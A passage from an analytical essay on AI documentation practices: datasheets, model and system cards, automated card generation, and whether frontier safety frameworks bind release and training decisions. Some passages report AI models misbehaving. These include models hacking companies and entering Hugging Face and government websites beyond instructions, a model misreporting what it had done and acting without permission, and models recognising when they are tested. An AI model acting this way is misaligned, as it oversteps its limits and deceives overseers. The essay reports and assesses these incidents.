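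Other results fit the theory better. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. An organisation that valued disclosure for the approval it brings would behave roughly this way, but so would one that simply found disclosure expensive.

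Companies were also more willing to report test results than to explain how they had obtained them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

### Long system cards

Frontier developers' system cards are too long, the opposite problem from the blank pages on Hugging Face. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, collected 22 model and system cards, totaling roughly 476,000 words, along with supporting material. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest.

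These documents are still hard to compare. Some concentrate on capabilities, others on safety or on the decision to release the model. The number of quantitative tests they report ranges from a handful to dozens. Even when two developers use the same test, they may give the model different tools or a different amount of time to reason, so the scores don't show which model did better. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers often have good reason to invent their own tests, because the existing ones no longer measure what worries them.

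A document's length doesn't show how candid it is on any particular subject. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the website that accompanies the article, puts the card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, but that total doesn't show what the words are about. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant fits the introduction, the whole section on data and training, and the start of the section on safety onto a single page.

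Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, suggests a better way to measure growth. The paper examines what large American companies wrote about AI in their financial filings between 2017 and 2025. The number of passages about AI per filing grew 6.3-fold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, while passages describing AI that the company was already using grew 3.3-fold. The share of passages about actual use therefore fell from about 26% to 13%. Karasan calls this dilution because the number of those passages still rose, and would have called it displacement if the number had fallen too.

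An assessor could count the checkable statements in a developer's successive system cards in the same way. If a card grew from 10,000 to 30,000 words and its checkable statements rose from 100 to 150, readers would have more facts but would have to get through twice as many words to find each one. If the number fell to 50 instead, the card would be longer but contain less checkable information. That would be more worrying, but neither result would show why the card grew. Karasan warns that text alone can't establish a company's motives, and that a passage that doesn't report actual use may still describe a serious risk.

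Some of the content in the long cards counts against the view that they are ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations that depend on ceremony to display confidence in their own work. Campsie and colleagues mention that Anthropic has reported signs that its models recognise when someone is testing them, and has acknowledged that this makes its tests a less reliable guide to real use. A company writing a card purely to reassure would probably leave that out. Still, candour about a model's behaviour doesn't guarantee candour about training data, and Anthropic's summaries of training data got the same middling grades as its competitors'.

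### Why the choice of scoring system matters

Overall scores can conflict so badly that they are close to useless without the list of questions behind them. Besides reading cards, Mamirov and colleagues had three language models search for documentation on 50 AI models and vote on how complete it was. xAI was in the top group, which scored about 80%. In the same year's Transparency Index, xAI scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last place.

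Much of the difference probably comes from what each project set out to measure. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their marks to safety evaluation and critical risks, and only 15% to data. The index has twelve indicators on how a company acquired its data, nine on computing power, and others on what happens after release. The methods also differ, and a vote among language models can be unanimous and wrong. Karasan also used a language model to classify text, but corrected its totals against 1,000 passages that a person had annotated.

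When judging one developer, a single answer is usually more useful than a total score. In the scheme that Mamirov and colleagues used, deceptive behaviour was worth 4 points per model, or 200 points for all 50, and the models lost 148 of them. An assessor can look for that particular gap in the document at hand. The 50 included vision models, for which a test of deception may make little sense, so the result doesn't show that 74% of developers were hiding something.

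### What a good document can and cannot show

A specific summary like the one for Apertus makes it somewhat less likely that the developer is concealing what it did. When a developer names its datasets, outsiders can look for problems in them, such as stolen books or private medical records. A company that wanted approval at the lowest risk would avoid naming any.

It is much weaker evidence that the template influenced the work. The Swiss team may have read the questions early and chosen its data accordingly, or it may equally have chosen the data for other reasons and described it accurately at publication. After the assessment, the team told Blankvoort and colleagues that it would take the problems they had found into account in its next summary. That shows that outside criticism can improve a document, but the team could make those improvements without changing any of its datasets.

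## Judging how the document was written, and by whom

A specific, candid datasheet might come from engineers who answered each question before they collected any data, or from a language model that processed the finished project's files in a minute. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, give three reasons why it can matter how somebody produced a text:

- The text may be evidence about its writer. A carefully tailored email from a student suggests real interest in a professor's work, because preparing it takes effort that an uninterested student would probably not make.
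- Writing may make the writer think. A judge who has to give written reasons may deliberate more carefully than one who only announces a result.
- The process may give the text its status. A will has legal effect only if the person making it follows the required procedure.

The writer's status matters little for a datasheet, unless a law requires a particular person to sign it. But a thoughtful answer about consent can be evidence that somebody looked into consent, and having to write it can prompt them to look.

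Using a language model to write the document can remove both benefits. Suppose the policy officer at the invented language-learning company had asked a model to write the consent answer from the terms of service. The model might have produced three paragraphs that sounded considerate about learners' privacy, even though nobody had checked what learners agreed to.

Thoughtful prose is now weaker evidence of an engaged team, even when people wrote it themselves, because readers know it could have been generated. If engaged teams used to be four times as likely as other teams to produce a thoughtful paragraph, that ratio falls towards one as the other teams start to generate similar paragraphs. Checkable facts, such as the names of datasets, keep more of their value as evidence.

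### Two meanings of "decoupling"

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use "decoupling" for the separation of a text from the activity of writing it. Institutional decoupling is the separation of a company's policies from its work, and either kind can occur without the other. Engineers might argue for a week about the datasheet's questions, drop half their recordings, and have a language model write up the decision. The questions would still have shaped the dataset, even though the engineers didn't write the text. The policy officer typed a vague answer by hand a week before the launch, and that document was still ceremonial.

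However, automatic drafting makes ceremonial documentation easier to produce. A company that wanted a presentable datasheet without changing its work used to need a person to write it, and that person had to read the questions and might have noticed a problem and told somebody. In the formerly Communist agency that adopted a budgeting system for show, the recruits who operated the system eventually helped to put it into real use. A company that uses software to produce documents for show may never hire such people.

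Automation also separates the two aims of a datasheet. When the creators of a dataset had to write its datasheet themselves, one document could both inform users and prompt the creators to reflect, and nobody had to decide which mattered more. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call this separation "second-order decoupling". They expect institutions to restore mainly what evaluators have lost. For example, a school that replaces essays with oral exams can again find out what its students know, but the students get less practice constructing and revising arguments. Similarly, a regulator who questions engineers after a model's release could learn a lot about how well they know the data, but too late to improve the dataset.

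An institution may also forget that writing a document had a purpose beyond producing a record. Trainee doctors who write their own clinical notes have to piece together scattered information and commit to an assessment. Hospitals are adopting software that writes these notes, which makes sense if a note is only a record. These are arguments with examples, and whether writing a datasheet has a similar benefit needs its own evidence.

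### What a datasheet does for its readers

An early experiment tested whether a datasheet helps people notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 people, mostly machine learning practitioners and students, a deliberately troubling project. A chain of jewellery shops wanted software to detect faces, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Participants received 171 photographs, of which about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men.

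Boyd randomly chose 11 of the participants to receive a datasheet too. All the participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do. Boyd then interviewed them, asking increasingly direct questions and ending with whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
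| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 participants read at least part of the datasheet, and the one who didn't was the only one who never raised an issue. Four people raised their first issue while reading it. Another joked that much of the datasheet was irrelevant to the task, then read its answer that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, and reported "starting to feel uncomfortable". A company writing to reassure its readers would have been tempted to leave that answer out.

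The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. If the same 11 people would have spoken up with or without a datasheet, random assignment would put at least seven of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The sessions also took place during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. And some participants may have noticed a problem but not thought it worth mentioning.

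Nearly everyone could name an issue when asked, so Boyd suggests that simply asking engineers about ethics may help a good deal. But if the question is on every form, engineers may eventually answer "no" out of habit, so occasional prompts might work better.

Boyd filled in the datasheet, so the experiment tested only the effect of reading one. Boyd was also candid in it, acknowledging that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. The result is therefore some evidence that reading a good datasheet helps, but it can't show how often practitioners write good ones or whether writing them helps.

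### What happened when practitioners filled one in

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. Between two interviews, they asked each person to answer the datasheet's 51 questions about a dataset from their recent work.

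Only one of the 11 datasheets analysed was consistently detailed. Most participants answered the first part of a question and ignored the follow-up. When they didn't know something, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked anyone else to confirm an answer. Five more or less answered "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for.

Participants cared mainly about whether the company had approved a dataset for a given use, and much less about whether anyone should use it. Interviewers had to prompt them, some more than once, before they connected the questions with responsible AI. One said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

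Other work and a lack of reward seem to explain the participants' thin answers better than ceremony does. Most of the datasets were for use inside the company, and the participants were writing their answers for researchers, so they had little outside approval to gain.

The study also provides only weak evidence that writing a datasheet fails to make people think. Heger and colleagues state that they were not evaluating datasheets. They handed out all the questions at once, without guidance on when to answer each, and participants answered for data they were already working with. Most chose datasets that grow continuously, although the questions were designed for static ones. Even so, a few people found the exercise thought-provoking, and one started thinking about other datasets.

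One team had already created its own short datasheet to record where data came from, after finding that a dataset it considered very useful was useless without that information. The team had a practical reason to keep records, whether or not outsiders approved.

The interviews also showed that one person often can't answer all the questions. Data scientists who received processed data did not always know how others had collected it, and trusted them to have done so properly. Engineers closer to the collection struggled with questions about labelling. If a single author completed a datasheet in one sitting, an assessor should ask which answers were guesses. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate templates for data, models and applications, so that each team documents what it is responsible for and links to the rest. It also recommends keeping each version unaltered,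 which would let an assessor see what a team knew at the time.

To isolate the effect of writing, researchers would have to randomly assign some teams to answer the questions before collecting data, and others to answer them afterwards or not at all. They could then count how often each group changed its plans. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) at least tries to intervene at the right time, by nudging data scientists to consider a model card's questions while they are developing the model.

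### Cards written by language models

Much recent research instead aims to spare developers the writing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents two systems based on language models. MCTidy sorts the text of an existing card into the sections of a standard template. MCGenie writes a new card from the files that accompany a model, such as its research paper and configuration files, and cites the files it used.

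They tested both on 48 long English cards for popular models on Hugging Face. MCTidy lost a median of 4.5% of a card's items of information and misplaced content in only 1.9% of sections. MCGenie's cards averaged about 0.9 for similarity to the originals, on a measure where 1 means nearly identical in meaning. A jury of language models compared the new cards with the files they cited and judged 26 of the 48 entirely correct. The other 22 each had errors in one to three sections.

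These are good results, but software can raise its similarity score by reproducing omissions. Some of the highest scores were for sections that were almost always empty, such as test results for combinations of groups. The designers of the model card particularly wanted those results, yet they were missing from 44 of the 48 original cards and 41 of the new ones. Similarity was lowest for sections that require judgement, such as recommendations, caveats and the reasons for choosing data. Twelve of the new cards had no caveats, compared with three of the originals.

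*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, covering 2,541 models and datasets that each have a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. For each one, a group of language models drafted a card from all three sources and edited it into a reference version. A model under test must write its own card from the paper alone. The benchmark measures how many of the reference card's completed fields the new card also fills, and other language models grade the content from 1 to 5 for qualities such as faithfulness and usefulness.

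The best model scored 4.55 for model cards and 4.30 for data cards, which describe datasets. It filled 79% of the fields in model cards and 70% in data cards. Across all the models tested, coverage was above 70% for model details and performance, but below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance. The tests used models from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

Even a perfect score would show only that a card matched its reference, which was also machine-written, although human experts checked a sample of 100. Software also can't report what nobody recorded. Toma and colleagues found that the research paper affected the quality of MCGenie's cards more than any other kind of file. If a team never noted whether people had consented, the software must either leave a blank or guess, and a fluent guess is worse than a blank. Neither test could measure whether a question had changed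 a developer's plans, because the models and datasets already existed. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as preliminary drafts that people must check.

### What automation would gain and lose

The case for automation is strong if the aim is to inform users. Software could write cards for the many Hugging Face models that lack one, use the same headings throughout, and update the cards whenever the files changed. Toma and colleagues point out that documentation takes time to write and that developers often don't make it a priority. Many of the practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted automation wherever possible, and one expected it to make the answers more accurate. It probably would for things like file sizes, dates and licences. Developers could spend the time saved on testing for the harms that the template covers.

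*Datasheets for Datasets* rejects automation because filling in a datasheet is meant to make people reflect. How much reflection automation removes depends on what people would have done otherwise. If engineers would have written "yes" and moved on, little is lost, and readers may get a fuller document. Much more is lost if the team would have taken the questions seriously. A company also might not put the time it saves toward safety.

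A sensible compromise would be to automate the facts that a computer can log and have people answer the questions that need a reason or a judgement, such as which uses to rule out. A language model could also be used to prompt people for answers instead of writing them. For example, when an engineer adds a new source of recordings, it could prompt them to state what the speakers agreed to, while there is still time to leave the recordings out. An assessor would still need evidence that the engineer had thought about the question and not just typed something to dismiss the prompt.

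### What to ask about the drafting

Some outside readers already want to know about the process behind these documents. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society, who examined completed model cards, system cards and similar documents. One participant thought that companies used thin documentation to get "the boxes checked" and rush out powerful systems. Participants wanted to know who had framed the problem a model was meant to solve, who had taken part in developing it, and how the company's incentives had affected decisions.

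They also worried that companies would publish documents only for their most presentable models. That is another reason for the assessor, rather than the company, to choose which cases to examine. The interviews record the opinions of a small and mostly American group, and can't show how common these practices are. The group may also have been unusually friendly to the industry, since some people declined to take part in research funded by a technology company.

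An assessor with access to the people involved can ask four questions about a document.

| Question | Good evidence of engagement | What could mislead an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it? | The people who chose and processed the data each answered for their own part | Engineers' names on a text that they only approved |
| When? | Dated drafts from before collection, with later revisions | A file that someone created early and left empty until the launch |
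| From what records? | Consent wording, test logs and notes on rejected options, all from the time | A tidy summary that someone wrote for the assessor |
| What could the drafter change? | The drafter could exclude data or delay its collection, and has done so | A right to "raise concerns" that nobody has to answer |

If a language model wrote the text, the assessor should ask for the instructions and files the company gave it. A model that worked from months of engineers' notes may have produced an accurate account of real deliberation. If it had only last year's datasheet and the terms of service, the new document is little evidence of anything that happened since that datasheet.

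The assessor can also pick one answer and ask the person responsible to explain it without preparation. Someone who worked on the consent question should remember why it was difficult or easy, and be able to point to a record from the time. The assessor can then ask what would have happened if the answer had been unacceptable.

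## Judging whether the document could affect training or release

How much a developer can do about an unacceptable answer depends on how far along the model is. A developer makes four main decisions about a model: which data to use, whether to start training, who inside the company may use the result, and whether to release it. The timing test is to identify which of these decisions were still open when the developer wrote the document, and who could have stopped each one.

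| Decision | What a document could still change | Who might stop it | Document most likely to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Which sources go in, and on what terms | Whoever approves new sources | A datasheet, if the team answers it during the work |
| Training | Whether the run starts, and how well the company protects it | Research leaders or the chief executive | A frontier safety framework |
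| Internal use | Who gets the model, and with which safeguards | Research and security leaders | A frontier safety framework |
| Release | Whether the public gets the model, and with which safeguards | The chief executive, and sometimes a government | A system card, if staff draft it before the decision |

Suppose the invented language-learning company chooses its recordings in January, starts training in March, gives the model to its staff in June and plans to release it on 15 September. If the policy officer answers the consent question on 8 September, only the release has yet to happen. Excluding the old recordings would have taken an engineer an afternoon in January, but by September the company would have to retrain the model, which might take three months and cost $2 million. A company can reverse almost any decision if it is willing to pay, so an assessor should ask what a change would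 have cost on the day the document was written, and whether anyone who read it could approve that cost.

A late document cannot have affected decisions the company had already made, but it may affect the next model. An assessor should therefore check whether the document's findings appear in the plans for that model.

Outsiders usually know only when a developer published a document, which may be long after staff ran the tests and drafted it. They also need to know which version of the model the tests covered, since further training can change how a model behaves. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, recorded that Anthropic ran its final round of safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

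A system card can most easily come too late to affect the decision to use a model internally, because staff may have used the model for months before the card is published. The policy researcher Alan Chan told reporters that models inside the companies often haven't gone through much safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, while running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A system card published at release would have come too late to prevent either incident, however candid it was.

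### Models released before their cards, or without them

At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in March 2025 without a model card. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. They also complained that the card lacked substantive detail on outside tests, and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in them. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks by the institute and other outside testers.

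Google's defence depends largely on what counts as a release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, adds that Google publishes such reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. But the public could already use the preview, and any harm it caused would have mattered just as much. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it.

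OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get a separate card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). This argument has some merit, since OpenAI had stronger reasoning models and a weaker model is less likely to have a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for. But a system card also covers ordinary failures and safeguards, which matter to customers whether or not the model is the company's best.

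Google and OpenAI both kept their general practice of reporting but argued that it did not yet apply, or did not apply at all, to the model in question. This is an easy way to separate a policy from the work, because the company can keep the policy and decide case by case what it covers. An assessor can guard against this by writing down, before the next release, which models the policy covers.

xAI gave no such argument. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed or would appear, and the company did not respond.

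A release without a card shows that publishing the card was not a condition of release, but it doesn't tell us whether the company tested the model or whether bad results would have stopped the release. The newsletter Transformer complained that because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, outsiders had no idea whether the company had done any safety evaluations.

Late cards are also weaker evidence of ceremonial adoption than they may seem. A company that wanted a card mainly for the approval it brings would have it ready on launch day, when journalists look for it. Google's delay brought it months of criticism. A shortage of time would explain the delay at least as well as ceremonial adoption does.

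The question of scope came up again in March 2026, when OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version for hard tasks. OpenAI's card for the next release, GPT-5.5, explains that GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model with more computing power for each answer, so the company generally treats results for the ordinary version as "strong proxies". It tests the Pro version separately where it judges that the extra computing could materially change the risks.

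This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating tests that would give the same results. But customers pay for the Pro version because it does better on hard tasks, and some dangerous tasks are hard. Unless OpenAI publishes enough results for comparison, outsiders have to trust its judgement about which ones would change.

OpenAI has otherwise documented its releases more thoroughly since GPT-4.1. By late 2026 its *Deployment safety* page listed cards or addenda for an image generator, an image classifier and routine updates to smaller models. The company published its card for GPT-6 Astra on release day and has since logged changes to it, such as a 22 September correction to health results that came from a misconfigured evaluation. But a card published on release day gives outsiders no chance to object beforehand, so any influence on the release decision has to come from drafts and test results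 inside the company.

### Findings that went with a changed decision

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in virtually every major operating system and browser. It could also write working exploits without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

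The tests were probably the main reason for the restriction. It fit what they found, because it gave people who defend software a head start over those who attack it. A company acting only for appearances could have released the model with a paragraph about responsible use. Anthropic may also have gained publicity from having a model considered too powerful to sell, but it gave up general sales of the model, so publicity is unlikely to be the full explanation. The card may have helped staff assemble the evidence, though they probably did not need one to notice thousands of vulnerabilities.

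Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. An assessor who looked only at the company's own committees would miss that a government could reopen the developer's decision.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but news reports described the decision differently. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported a decision not to release the model. The most detailed account, Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), draws on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI had planned to launch the model within days or weeks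 but decided to work on the safety of future models instead, so "cancelled" seems the best description.

Zeff reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about continuing with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, before the release decision was final, and the company didn't release the model even though it was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks. This is fairly good evidence that safety tests can change a release decision at OpenAI.

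It is much weaker evidence that a document did so. OpenAI publishes cards at launch, so there was no public card to influence anyone. The company's Preparedness Framework may not have required the cancellation either. The April 2025 version called for systematic tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but did not list honesty or asking permission. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but Fazl Barez of Oxford University pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two areas where it fell short. Barez and other academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Barez also wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions.

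Outside events may also have contributed to the cancellation. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. The cancellation also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. These circumstances gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to look careful. Cancelling another model when it is under less outside pressure would be better evidence that test results regularly determine what it releases.

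The September training pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face, which chief executive Sam Altman said had forced the company to stop, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In both cases something had already gone wrong outside the company. The pauses show that OpenAI's leaders can stop training, but a safety document is supposed to make them stop before something goes wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in response to an earlier round of slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

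Anthropic's delay came earlier in a model's life than any of these. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

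This case does very well on timing, because the training run had not begun and the people who made the decision had the authority to stop it. But Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, which suggests that its leaders chose to wait and were not bound by a rule published in advance. He had already called for a slowdown in AI development in September, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The decision would fit Haack and Schoeneborn's idea of moral entrapment, since a chief executive who has publicly asked an industry to slow down may find it awkward to speed up.

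Outsiders can't easily check that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November, but they can check what it does next. If the company publishes what it improved, and would have waited longer had it fallen short, then the higher standard controlled when training started. If pretraining begins in January whether or not the standard is met, the delay only moved the start date.

### Whether frontier safety frameworks bind

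A frontier safety framework is more likely than a card to pass the timing test, because a company writes it before it has the model. But an early document is of little use if its text lets the company do as it likes.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework using affordance analysis, which studies what an object makes easier or harder for particular people to do. For example, a sign telling drivers to slow down is a request they can ignore, but a locked gate stops them. They classified the framework's provisions on a scale from "allow", the weakest effect, to "demand", a requirement that nobody can work around. They did this for the provisions as they applied to the chief executive, the internal Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards, and the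 board's safety committee. They also compared the framework's priorities with a catalogue that sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories.

They found that the framework prioritised tests in only three of the 24 categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The framework requested these tests but did not require any of them. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, is responsible for its resources, and can reject its recommendations or decide without it. The board's committee oversees those decisions.

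Part of this result follows from the method. No voluntary policy can physically stop a chief executive, so by this standard practically every company's framework would demand nothing, even one that the company follows exactly. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework "encourages" the release of models with a medium capability for severe harm, because it sets no additional safeguards for them, but "allows" would be fairer. A framework for catastrophic risks will also naturally leave out many of the 24 categories, such as unfair discrimination, which a company may handle elsewhere.

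The finding about the chief executive is more useful, because OpenAI could have written that provision differently. It identifies who could have stopped a release, which is needed for the timing test. The advisory group could object to a release but not block it. The chief executive could block it, but also has the most responsibility for the company's commercial success. Westphal and Zajac found that companies with powerful chief executives completed less of their buyback plans. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

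*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it publishes a score, supporting quotations, the reasons for the score and a suggested improvement.

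Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practices there would have scored 75%, while the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

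Low scores in a comparison with nuclear power don't prove bad faith, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such scores may be natural for a young field. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore score badly and behave well, or the reverse.

They found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. Its practice can hardly conflict with such a policy, so an assessor who looks for decoupling and finds no gap has learned almost nothing. Buyback plans were easier to check because each one gave a number of shares.

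The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the effectiveness of these frameworks as uncertain. Analysis of the texts can support little more than that, because a loosely worded policy may still guide people who believe in it, and a strict one may have no effect if the chief executive ignores it. The remaining evidence is what companies did when a model approached a threshold.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is one example. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and the company strengthened its protections accordingly. OpenAI had announced before the release that only a group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The company had defined a threshold in advance, a test showed that the model had crossed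 it, and the terms of release changed. Although OpenAI is the only source for most of this, and the recent attack on Hugging Face would have been reason enough to tighten security, the sequence is what one would expect from a framework that works.

Anthropic (2026) also reports that it developed better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous content, to comply with the rules on chemical and biological weapons in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models above a certain capability level, and Anthropic activated them in May 2025. A company worried about biological weapons might have built the classifiers anyway, so an assessor would want dated internal plans to confirm that the policy was the reason.

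### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a commitment by changing it before it applies. The old version of Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause if necessary, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
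- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that considered the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

An executive put the point about competition more bluntly, telling *TIME* that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This is the least convincing reason for a change of mind, because Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The ambiguity of the tests is a more persuasive reason, because a company could hardly have known how its tests would perform on models that did not yet exist.

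Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic will grade itself against the goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. Outside experts will review the risk reports in certain circumstances.

Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Such definitions would have been a textbook way to keep an impressive policy with little effect. Publicly withdrawing the promise was more honest, though still a loss for anyone who had relied on it. Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so the promise was never tested there. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many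 outsiders who followed the matter closely believed that the company had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies had made their promises conditional on what competitors did. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one careless developer can free all the others to relax theirs. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

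Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway. A company can therefore show restraint without a written promise, and an assessor who looked only at the policy would have predicted Anthropic's behaviour badly. But Anthropic could also have started in November, and outsiders would have had no published rule to cite against it.

Stelling and colleagues found that some other commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company publishes no change log. An assessor should therefore save each version of a framework. When a new model comes out, the assessor can apply the oldest version to the published test results and check whether it would have required a pause or safeguard that the current version does not.

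## Judging practice from inside the company

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after worrying test results, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone at the company consulted a written policy before deciding. The minutes of one meeting might show whether they did. A public document gives only the company's account, without the drafts, objections or rejected options.

A company also can't publish what it doesn't know. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An honest engineer who described those classifiers during that time could have misled readers without realising it. Someone has to test the safeguard or read its logs to find such a gap.

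Academic researchers have interviewed staff, mostly at large technology companies, to try to learn how practice compares with the documents. More recently, outside evaluators have examined internal reports and data at frontier developers.

### Ethics staff who have to persuade

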